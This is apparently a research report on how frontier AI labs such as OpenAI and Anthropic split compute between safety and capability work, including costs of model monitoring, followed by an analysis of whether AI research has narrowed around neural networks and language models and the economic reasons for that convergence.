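Many research jobs also had to wait until OpenAI could move them into more secure computing environments. The company moved safety and alignment jobs first, which gave safety researchers an advantage while others waited but did not set a lasting share of compute for safety.

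OpenAI also said it was continuing to invest "aggressively" in alignment research. It gave no amount and did not report moving compute there from capability research. The GPU counts from the week after August 7 suggest that most of the chips taken off Astra-class training went to training and experiments on other models. The pause slowed some capability work, but there is no good evidence that alignment research gained a larger share of the chips as a result.

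OpenAI gave an estimate only for the extra monitoring of its models, which it said uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though the share varies a lot between jobs. The monitoring requirement applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of one called Sol use tools, and to any use of tools by Astra. A spokesperson said the cost comes from internal research and OpenAI would not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

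The other costs are harder to measure. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards but gave no figure. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the compute for investigating the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The higher estimate is about 0.04% of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025, a figure from leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* discusses. Delaying a large training run could cost far more than the investigation, particularly if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime.

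### Two different 20 percents

The monitoring figure measures something different from the 2023 pledge, though the two sound similar. Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the monitoring figure is not even 20% of all OpenAI's internal inference.

If a lab has 100 units of compute and gives 20% to safety research, the researchers get 20 units. If it instead monitors 30 units of inference, and monitoring adds 20% to the compute this inference needs, the monitoring takes 0.20 × 30 = 6 units. The first policy therefore uses more than three times as much compute as the second.

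The figure of 30 units is hypothetical, because OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors. A larger share would bring the two amounts closer together, but they could never be equal with a fixed supply of chips, because monitoring 83.3 units would take the remaining 16.7 of the lab's 100 units.

Monitoring and safety research also use compute for different purposes. Monitoring can catch a model doing something dangerous and may produce useful data for researchers. But it is mostly an ongoing operation, like routine refusal training, and the compute it needs grows with the amount of work the models do. Safety researchers with 20 units of their own could test a new alignment method or study why a model misbehaved. A lab could devote a lot of compute to monitoring and still have too little for research on how to make its models need less monitoring.

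### Why Anthropic did not slow down

A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to slow down because its safeguards were good enough. It cited a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as the safeguards held, according to The Next Web.

This argument holds only if the safeguards work. Heath suggests other explanations for the difference between the companies. Anthropic might be ahead on alignment, or its unreleased models might be less capable and so not yet show the same problems. It might also have seen warning signs that it had not discussed. These are guesses, and the public evidence does not show which is right.

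On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's investor prospectus as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with any wider slowdown depending on the rest of the industry. The prospectus also gives a commercial reason to continue. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

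METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR studied internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed staff. It did the work at Anthropic's invitation and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

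According to the prospectus, Anthropic has held back in smaller ways, delaying some releases and initially limiting who could use new models so that safety measures could keep pace. Such a delay can reduce the company's sales, but it does not necessarily move any chips from capability research to safety research.

### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one part can stand in for another. Anthropic draws on the pool for research, developing models, serving customers and internal use, and plans it as a whole instead of workload by workload. The company also warns investors that it could end up with equipment that does not suit its needs, so the pool is not fully interchangeable.

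This way of planning makes the split hard for outsiders to see. Anthropic may not have a fixed number of chips set aside for safety that it could publish, and it would have to classify its computing jobs to find out how much compute safety research used.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the accounts to calculate the most that Anthropic could have spent on compute for paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) puts this maximum at 38% of compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026, so at least 62% and then at least 73% went to other uses. The table shows these figures alongside estimates by Epoch AI that Gan cites.

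| Company and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Research and development | Epoch AI estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Research and development | Epoch AI estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and development | Epoch AI estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers | Gan, from the prospectus |
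| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers | Gan, from the prospectus |

The 73% includes free use of Claude and Anthropic's own everyday use of its models, as well as all research, so the share that went to research alone could be much lower. The 62% and 73% figures are also minimums, so the rise from one to the other is weaker evidence than a rise in the share itself would be.

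According to the prospectus, which Gan cites, demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that the company sells less inference than customers would buy, because it wants to keep compute for research. If so, Anthropic values an extra chip for research more than the money it could earn by using that chip to serve customers.

None of the shares in the table separates safety research from capability research. Anthropic published a figure for this in September 2026, along with measurements of how much AI research its models do and how well it oversees them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it would expect the numbers to change if AI companies agreed to slow down together. Gan reports that about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety, an estimate that covers one week and relies on best-effort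 labels. The share could be very different in another week, or if Anthropic changed how it labels work that serves both purposes.

Even so, the 6% allows a rough estimate of what a lab might spend on compute for its own safety research. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If between 50% and 73% of this paid for research, and 6% of the research was on safety, the safety share would be about $270 million to $390 million in six months. Coefficient Giving, the largest outside funder, committed $351 million to AI safety in all of 2025. The estimate applies one week's labels to half a year of spending, so it could easily be far off. But it suggests that a frontier lab can spend as much on safety compute as the largest outside funder spends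 on its entire safety programme, even when most of the lab's research compute goes to other things.

Shares also don't show how much total spending has grown. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026. If safety research had kept the same share, its compute spending would have quadrupled too. That would benefit safety researchers, though spending on capability research could have quadrupled as well.

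Small percentages of Anthropic's compute spending will matter even more if its plans work out. The company expects to spend up to $567 billion on compute, Forlini reports. One percent of that would be up to $5.7 billion, several times what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

OpenAI's leaked accounts are less useful for showing how it divides its compute. Nearly half of the company's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors, but those payments don't show whether the compute was used to run experiments or to answer customers' questions.

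Employees' own use of models further blurs the categories. By mid-August 2026, a researcher at the 90th percentile of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $7,000 of AI output a day at the prices outside customers pay, more than ten times as much as the median researcher. This is inference, but it serves research, so a company that counted all its inference as customer service would understate its research share.

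### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

The capital spending that Alphabet and Meta publish doesn't show how much compute Google DeepMind or Meta's AI researchers use, or how much of it goes to safety.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share from what the labs publish. A commenter on it points out that this can mislead because labs rarely publish research that would help competitors build better language models, but often publish safety research and work in other sciences. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of other science, so safety makes up a smaller part of its papers than it would if the company worked only on language models. Another participant expected successful language model work to be published after perhaps six months, but the commenter replied that frontier labs seldom release it. Paper counts are also a poor measure of compute, since a paper might need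 anywhere from a few chips to thousands.

SpaceX's AI division trains its own models, but SpaceX also rents capacity in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the investment site inter.capital, which cites SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus. For comparison, Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure bill averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026.

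Either company can leave the deal with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could have much more compute for its own research within a few months. How the rented chips are counted also depends on whose records a figure comes from. SpaceX can count them as serving a customer, while Anthropic may be using them to train a model or to test whether one is safe.

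## Has AI research narrowed around one approach?

Most AI researchers now use the same family of methods, neural networks, and a fast-growing share of their papers is about language models. The range of questions they study has narrowed much less than the range of methods. Published papers are the best record of what researchers work on.

### Measuring diversity

Thematic diversity has three parts. Variety is the number of topics a body of research covers. Balance is how evenly the papers divide among those topics. Disparity is how different the topics are from each other. A field with 50 topics has high variety, but it has poor balance if 95% of the papers are about one of them, and low disparity if all 50 are slightly different ways of labelling photographs.

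The Rao-Stirling index combines all three parts in one number. For every pair of topics, you multiply one topic's share of the papers by the other's share and by the distance between them, then add up the results:

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of topics i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, from 0 for identical topics to 1 for completely different ones. This is how it works for three topics:

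| Shares of the papers | Distances | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | All 1 | 0.11 + 0.11 + 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | All 1 | 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.01 | 0.17 |
| One third each | Two topics 0.2 apart, the other distances 1 | 0.11 + 0.11 + 0.02 | 0.24 |

In the second row all three topics survive, but the index falls by half because one of them dominates. In the third row the papers divide evenly, but two of the topics are nearly the same. If each paper has one topic, doubling the index gives the average distance between two papers picked at random. (Some researchers count each pair in both directions, which doubles every value but changes no comparison.)

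### AI research up to 2020

The best-known measurement is in *A narrowing of AI research?* by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022). They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, usually before peer review. To find the AI papers, they took about 89,000 from arXiv's four core AI categories and searched the other categories for papers that used the same technical terms unusually often. AI papers made up 20% of everything posted in the first half of 2020, and 60% of all the AI papers they found were posted after 2018.

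They then used a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to appear in the same abstracts. One topic, for example, contained "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare". The model also estimates how much of each paper belongs to each topic. After the researchers removed generic and uninterpretable topics, about 560 remained. They treated two topics as close if the topics often appeared in the same papers.

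They measured diversity with three metrics, each calculated in three ways, for nine measures in all. The metrics were balance alone, the Rao-Stirling index, and Weitzman's metric, which adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each topic has. A field in which almost everyone works on one topic can still score high on Weitzman's metric if a few people work on many unusual topics.

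Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and were flat from about 2017. Weitzman's metric rose and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues checked the result with a different definition of AI, a different topic model, and a sample with the same number of papers from every year between 2010 and 2020. Each check showed the same general pattern of a rise in the mid-2010s followed by a plateau and, in some versions, a decline. So AI research had clearly stopped getting more diverse, but the evidence that it had become less diverse was weak. The published curves are also standardised, so they show when diversity rose or fell but not by how much.

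### One method, many questions

Topic diversity rose after 2012, just as deep learning was taking over, probably because the topics include both methods, such as swarm optimisation, and questions, such as how epidemics spread. Researchers can converge on one method while using it to study more and more questions.

The same set of papers can look diverse when grouped by topic but narrow when grouped by method. In a hypothetical set of 100 papers, there are 20 each on translation, medical scans, robots, weather and fraud. Ninety of the papers use neural networks and ten use symbolic methods. If the distance between any two categories is 1, the Rao-Stirling diversity index by topic is 0.40, because there are ten pairs of topics and each adds 0.2 × 0.2. The index by method is only 0.09, from 0.9 × 0.1.

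Klinger's data are consistent with this. Vision and language topics grew rapidly as deep learning spread through them. Topics in health, education and ethics also grew rapidly. Symbolic topics declined in prominence, and statistical methods outside deep learning declined slightly.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) estimated how many papers researchers published on each of several machine learning techniques from 1993 to 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. Work on the main alternatives, such as decision trees and support vector machines, stayed roughly level, so their share of the field shrank. For example, if researchers publish 500 papers a year on a method while the field grows from 2,000 papers a year to 20,000, the method's share falls from 25% to 2.5%, though as many people as before may be working on it.

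Theoretical work has also lost share while growing in volume. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Purely theoretical work fell from 10% of papers in 2014 to 6% in 2024, but the conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024, so the number of theoretical papers grew about sixfold. This growth should reassure someone who worries that theory is dying out, but not someone who worries that nearly all new researchers and new money go elsewhere.

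### How benchmarks helped one method win

Koch and Peterson trace the convergence to a change in how AI researchers judged each other's work in the 1980s. Until then, rival groups argued about theories of intelligence and rarely settled anything, and government funders lost patience. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at the US military research agency DARPA, proposed a competition. Teams would build speech recognition systems, DARPA would test them on unseen recordings, and the team whose system transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. This kind of test, with a fixed task, a fixed dataset and a single score, is called a benchmark.

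The first competition, in 1987, had two entrants. A rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University narrowly lost to a statistical model from the company BBN Technologies. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical approach won easily. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but the scores settled the argument after years of debate. Benchmarks spread from speech to language, vision and the rest of machine learning, and a record score gradually became almost a requirement for publication at the main conferences.

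In the 1990s and 2000s, any method that scored well got attention, whatever theory lay behind it, and at first this helped keep the field varied. Data and computing power were scarce enough that several families of methods stayed competitive. Researchers also still cared about qualities other than accuracy. For instance, many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that could learn from little data. Tables that listed only accuracy later replaced most of these plots.

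AI research shifted toward neural networks after 2012, when one called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, by more than ten percentage points. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network. The main difference was that its makers trained it on graphics chips, which let them increase the number of adjustable values from about 10,000 to 60 million. After that, bigger networks and datasets kept raising scores, and other methods benefited less from the extra computing power. The safest way for a researcher to get a record score was to make a small improvement to the current best network.

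*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint with a similar argument, adds that large networks and benchmarks reinforced each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks are good at. It is hard to see how a large network works, so reviewers have less to judge it by besides its score.

Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. They don't think it was simply a mistake, since AI made its fastest progress under this system. It is hard to know how much of the convergence benchmarks caused. Cheap graphics chips and huge datasets arrived at about the same time, and a method that works much better than its rivals would probably have attracted most researchers anyway. But benchmarks did give researchers little reason to work on a method whose advantages, such as being easy to explain or needing little data,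 did not raise the score.

### Language models since 2020

Klinger's data end before ChatGPT, and Koch and Peterson's publication counts end in 2018. Newer counts show that the field has shifted again, from neural networks in general towards language models.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five major conferences between 2017 and 2025.

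| Year | All papers | Papers with a "language model" keyword | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Under 340 | Under 4% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% |

The keywords came mostly from titles and authors' own lists, so the count misses papers that use a language model without naming it there. Still, four-fifths of the papers in 2025 had no language-model keyword, and other approaches also grew. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually turning random noise into a picture, went from almost nothing before 2021 to about 2,100 papers in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, while its share stayed at around 6%.

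The questions studied at ACL, the leading conference on language processing, also show signs of narrowing. The five biggest topics take up a growing share of the papers, while work on several older problems, such as deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, has levelled off or declined. Some of these problems may have faded because one large model now handles them all reasonably well, rather than because researchers neglected them. New topics have also appeared within the dominant approach. Papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers, rose from one across the five conferences in 2023 to 97 in 2025.

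Research on alternatives to the standard design of language models is growing quickly, but it started from very few papers. The number of papers on state space models, which process long texts with less computation, rose from 3 in 2023 to 42 in 2025. The number on world models, the approach AMI Labs is pursuing, rose from 4 to 40. Together, the two made up about 0.4% of the 2025 papers. Both approaches usually still rely on neural networks.

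Some neighbouring fields have shifted further towards language models than the AI conferences have. According to The Shape of Code (2026), a software engineering blog, about 70% of new software engineering papers on arXiv mention language models, AI or agents in the title or abstract. The search terms are broad, and researchers wrote about software "agents" long before language models, so the share of papers about language models is probably somewhat lower.

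The most recent measure of diversity comes from *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2.5 million papers from five disciplines between 2015 and 2025. The researchers scored pairs of papers by how much their words and technical terms overlapped, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. The average score in computer science fell almost in a straight line over the decade, meaning its papers became more alike, while the scores in mathematics and physics stayed flat. The fall began years before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021. The researchers attribute it to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI.

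This doesn't necessarily contradict Klinger's finding that diversity rose until 2017, because Bekkerman's study covers all of computer science, not just AI. AI has become a much bigger part of computer science, so two papers picked at random are now more likely to both be about AI. The average distance would therefore fall even if AI research were as varied as ever. This makes the measure good evidence that AI now makes up much of computer science, but weaker evidence that AI research has narrowed.

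Similar formatting can also make papers look more alike than they are. Much of the apparent rapid fall in biomedical papers' diversity after 2022 disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues filtered out 105 stock terms about things like licences and authors' roles. Computer science papers have also become more standardised, and the share that follow a common seven-section order rose from 1% to 19% over the decade. Section headings are unlikely to explain the whole decline in their diversity, though, because Bekkerman and colleagues found deep learning and generative AI among the terms that computer science papers increasingly share.

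### Is company research narrower?

Klinger and colleagues also asked whether companies work on fewer topics than universities. A large collection of papers usually covers more topics than a small one, so they compared samples of equal size. They drew 1,000 papers with at least one company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015, and repeated this 30 times for each measure of diversity. The company papers were less diverse on all nine.

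This result might partly reflect how few companies there are. A handful of large firms, led by Google, Microsoft and IBM, account for much of the company research, while the other papers come from universities all over the world. Papers from a few organisations will tend to be more alike than papers from hundreds, even if no single company is narrower than a typical university.

Klinger and colleagues compared the 188 organisations that had published at least 75 AI papers. They used regressions to estimate how the diversity of an organisation's research between 2018 and 2020 depended on whether it was a company, how many papers it published, and the year. They ran two versions for each of nine diversity measures, which gave 18 estimates of the effect of being a company.

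These estimates are weaker than they appear in the published table. Every coefficient there has at least one star, which normally marks statistical significance, even one with a t-value of 0.08. A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call an estimate significant only if its t-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Only 5 of the 18 company estimates meet that threshold. All five are negative, meaning companies are narrower, and 10 of the other 13 are also negative.

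Three of the five come from versions that also gave every organisation its own baseline level of diversity. Because a company stays a company from year to year, its baseline already includes any effect of being a company, and the regression has no clear way to separate the two. Without those versions, two of nine estimates pass. The regressions suggest that companies are narrower but don't firmly establish it.

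The regressions show most clearly that organisations with more papers cover more topics. The estimated effect of the year was mostly positive but weak, so individual organisations were probably not getting narrower. The field as a whole can still stagnate if organisations all branch out into the same new topics.

Some of the most prestigious universities also had a narrow range of research topics for their size. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were in the least diverse group along with Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. Smaller universities, many of them outside the United States, seemed to do more to sustain research on unusual topics. A policy that moved research from companies to elite universities might therefore add less diversity than its supporters expect.

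Companies concentrated on language, vision, search, recommendations, advertising and the hardware that runs neural networks. Academic researchers did relatively more work on medicine, epidemics, law and ethics, and on older techniques such as swarm optimisation. But companies were over-represented in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, such as a stop sign with a few stickers that a car's vision system reads as a speed limit sign. This research addresses robustness, an important part of reliability, so a company with a narrow research programme can still work on some of the weaknesses of its main method.

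*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of how norms and practices in AI research have changed, cites both Klinger's paper and work by Frank as showing that AI research with industry involvement increasingly focuses on a limited number of tasks and methods.

### How much of the research comes from companies?

If companies' research is somewhat narrower, their share of the field's work matters. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson addressed this in *Science* in 2023. MIT Sloan reports that they found industry was taking the lead in basic AI research, traditionally done by universities, and that academics were being "priced out". Almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

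Industry's share looks very different depending on whether you count papers or models.

| Measure | Industry's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% in 2000; 38% in 2020 | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
| Language-processing papers with an industry author, 2000 to 2024 | 28% | *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024 (2025)* |
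| Language-processing papers with only industry authors, 2000 to 2024 | 3% | *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* |
| Papers at top AI conferences with Big Tech funding | 11% in 2020; 9% in 2022 | *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact (2025)* |
| Time with the best score on 20 AI benchmarks, alone or with universities | 62% before 2017; 91% since 2020 | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
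| The largest AI models | 11% in 2010; 96% in 2021 | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
| Notable models | 91.6% in 2025 | Stanford HAI |

Companies contribute to a large minority of papers, usually with academic co-authors, but they build nearly all the leading models. Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, made 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied arXiv's main AI category, which grew from 12,520 papers in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025. Among the papers whose authors' employers they could identify, 38% had an industry author in 2021 and 35% in 2025. They couldn't classify more than a third of the 2025 papers, but hand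 checks of 50 of these suggest that about 36% of all 2025 papers had an industry author. Companies and universities also wrote fewer papers together than they would have if authors had teamed up at random.

Companies' share of papers can fall even if their share of the research doesn't, because leading labs seldom publish their work on language models. Paper counts also don't reflect how much compute each paper took. A diversity index that weighted research by its cost would almost certainly show much more concentration on large models than any of these counts do.

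Published company research also has more influence than its volume suggests. In Klinger's data, papers with a company author received 26 citations on average, against 14 for the rest. After the researchers adjusted for topic, year and number of institutions, company papers still received roughly twice as many. About 60% of company papers had a university co-author, and companies' most frequent partners included Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, MIT and Berkeley, all among the narrow universities. Companies may be drawing these universities towards their own interests, or they may choose partners who already share them. Klinger and colleagues did not test which, but they suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies to see whether their topics change.

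## Why do researchers and investors converge on one approach?

Researchers and investors favour large models partly because their returns are easier to predict than those of rival methods, and partly because today's chips, software and skills already suit them. Competition adds to the convergence, because people trying to win a prize or a market can often do better in a crowded field than in a neglected one. Economists and philosophers of science have modelled most of these pressures, but mostly outside AI. Their models can therefore be used to explain how convergence might waste effort, but not to estimate how much is wasted in AI research.

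### Predictable returns

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its number of adjustable values, or to the amount of data or compute used to train it. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When compute was used efficiently, loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89.

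This regularity lets a lab use cheap training runs to forecast an expensive one. Here is an example with invented costs and losses:

| Cost of the run | Loss | How the lab knows |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3.00 | Measured |
| $100,000 | 2.67 | Measured |
| $1 million | 2.38 | Measured |
| $10 million | 2.12 | Forecast |
| $100 million | 1.89 | Forecast |

The three small runs cost $1.11 million in total, and the lab can use them to estimate what $100 million will buy. OpenAI similarly predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its 2023 technical report.

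The forecast doesn't show that the large run is worth its price. Each tenfold increase in spending brings a smaller improvement than the last, and customers pay for useful work, which loss measures only indirectly. The curve also depends on the training method. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that labs had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat one four times its size that had used about the same compute. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's large training runs are still experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

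Still, most rival methods lack even a rough forecast. Suppose a company can afford one project costing $100 million. A larger language model will almost certainly be worth $150 million. A rival method has a 5% chance of being worth $4 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its average value is higher, at $200 million, but a company that chooses it has a 95% chance of losing its $100 million. If the projects' outcomes are independent, an investor with money in 100 of them has less than a 1% chance that all of them fail. This may help explain why AMI Labs and other companies with unusual approaches could raise billions from investors while researchers inside large labs struggled to get chips for unusual ideas.

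OpenAI decided to concentrate on very scalable directions around 2017, persuaded by projects that included systems that learned by playing against themselves, robotics, and an early kind of language model. Pachocki, its chief scientist, recalls that the company also saw this as the only way to stay at the frontier. He now gives the same reason for OpenAI's focus on using AI to improve AI, but adds that greatly speeding up deep learning research may not be the right choice for the research community as a whole.

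Labs also copy one another's successes quickly. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, explains in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that a new technique often brings easy early gains, because nobody has yet applied the available compute and data to it. OpenAI took years to develop a way to train models to reason at length, but Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had their own versions within months. McGrew expected every lab to focus on this method.

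Investors can copy one another even when their private information points the other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes an example of this, called an "information cascade". Almost everyone in a group has private information that Nissan shares are a better buy than General Motors shares, but the first person to act is one of the few who think the opposite, and buys General Motors. The second takes this as evidence and buys General Motors too. The third sees two purchases and does the same, and the group never learns that most of its members had information favoring Nissan. Cascades probably explain less of the investment in large models than of the investment in assets with no track record, since investors in large models can also look at benchmark scores and revenue.

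Some prominent researchers doubt that scaling will keep improving models as much as it has. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and expected another age of research to follow. He predicted that making models 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. Ten months later, Pachocki wrote that AI was still becoming more intelligent as computers grew, and that models were starting to advance science. Both work at companies whose plans depend on their being right. Investors are willing to fund both views, and have given Sutskever's company $3 billion.

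### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

A technology can also stay dominant because many people already use it. In a 1989 paper on competing technologies, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen even when an alternative would eventually have been better.

Suppose each new researcher picks the more productive of two methods. Method A starts with a productivity of 10 and gains 1 for every ten people who use it, because users write software, find mistakes and train students. Method B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten users. The first researcher chooses A, and so does everyone after. Once fifty people use A, its productivity is 15. B's would be 19 if all fifty used it instead, but anyone who switches alone gets only 4, so nobody switches. This is lock-in, where a dominant technology is hard to leave even after its faults are known.

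The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that it became standard because typists learned the layout that offices owned and offices bought the layout that typists knew, and that better layouts came too late. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better layout was weak, and that some of it came from tests connected with the inventor of the main rival. In AI too, the fact that a method is dominant, or even hard to abandon, does not show that a better one was available.

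Sara Hooker applied a similar idea to AI in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The decades-old ideas behind AlexNet won it when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips, which engineers had designed for video games. These chips can do many multiplications at once, and multiplications make up most of a neural network's computation.

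A method that needs less arithmetic can still run more slowly if it leaves most of a chip idle. Suppose one method needs 100 units of arithmetic and uses half of a chip's capacity, while a rival needs only 30 units but has irregular steps that limit it to 5% of capacity. The first takes 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 units of time, and the rival takes 30 ÷ 0.05 = 600, three times as long. A researcher comparing them on today's chips will reasonably choose the first. Chip designers will then improve their chips for the method that most customers use, which widens the gap.

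It is hard to say how much of large models' success comes from this kind of luck. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. They valued it partly because it could do more of its work in parallel than earlier designs. They adapted the method to the hardware, so it fit well partly because of their work. Many alternatives also run well on the same chips because they are also neural networks. The lottery is a bigger obstacle for symbolic methods and for networks that use only a few scattered connections at a time.

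Lock-in is also weaker when knowledge passes easily between technologies. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2025) finds that clean energy can catch up with fossil fuels by using knowledge from fossil fuel technology, which can make a massive government push unnecessary. World models can benefit from work on language models in much the same way, since they can use the same chips, much of the same software and people with the same training, but a method built on formal logic can reuse less of this.

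### Research that pays off too late

Even without lock-in, innovators may neglect technologies that will be useful later. Until the 2000s, almost all transport research went into petrol vehicles, although many people expected a large future market for alternatives. Acemoglu (2012) uses this example in *Diversity and Technological Progress* to ask whether we should expect such neglect from a market even when everyone knows that demand may shift.

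The simplest version of the model has two periods and one scientist, who divides time between a current technology and an alternative. The scientist can sell an improvement to the current technology immediately, but an improvement to the alternative earns nothing unless the alternative takes over in the second period. In the meantime, someone else may build a better version of either invention, and the scientist's version then stops earning money.

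Suppose an improvement raises a technology's value from 1 to 1.2 and the alternative has a 50% chance of taking over. The table gives the expected value of a successful improvement.

| Chance that someone overtakes the scientist | Scientist's return: current technology | Scientist's return: alternative | Value to society: current technology | Value to society: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.86 | 0.66 |
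| 90% | 1.26 | 0.06 | 1.91 | 0.71 |

In the 50% row, improving the current technology earns the scientist 1.2 immediately. It earns another 1.2 later if the technology stays in use and nobody overtakes the scientist, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The expected total is therefore 1.2 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.50. Improving the alternative earns nothing immediately, so its expected value is only 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30. Society also benefits when someone builds on the scientist's work and raises the value to 1.44. This adds 0.25 × 1.44 = 0.36 to the value of improving either technology, which more than doubles the value for the alternative but raises it by only about a quarter for the current technology.

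Faster progress makes the problem worse. When the chance of being overtaken is 90%, the scientist earns 21 times as much from improving the current technology, even though that work is worth less than three times as much to society. In AI, where a leading model can look dated within a year, someone developing a method that might be useful in ten years is unlikely to still own the best version by then.

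The result depends on the assumptions that later inventors build on earlier work without paying for it, that each version replaces the last, and that the alternative earns nothing until it takes over. In Acemoglu's full model, which has many products and scientists, moving a few scientists to alternatives raises long-run growth only if successors replace existing technologies often enough. Nobody knows whether or when another approach will replace large AI models, so we can't tell whether AI research meets this condition.

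Patents don't solve the problem, because a patent doesn't reward an inventor for everything that others later build on the idea. Acemoglu points out that under a system that did, laser companies would pay royalties to Einstein. Having researchers with different skills, tastes and beliefs partly remedies the problem. Yann LeCun, for example, founded AMI Labs because of his unusual doubts about language models. If he is right, the field will benefit from his stubbornness, and if he is wrong, the investors who chose the risk will bear most of the cost.

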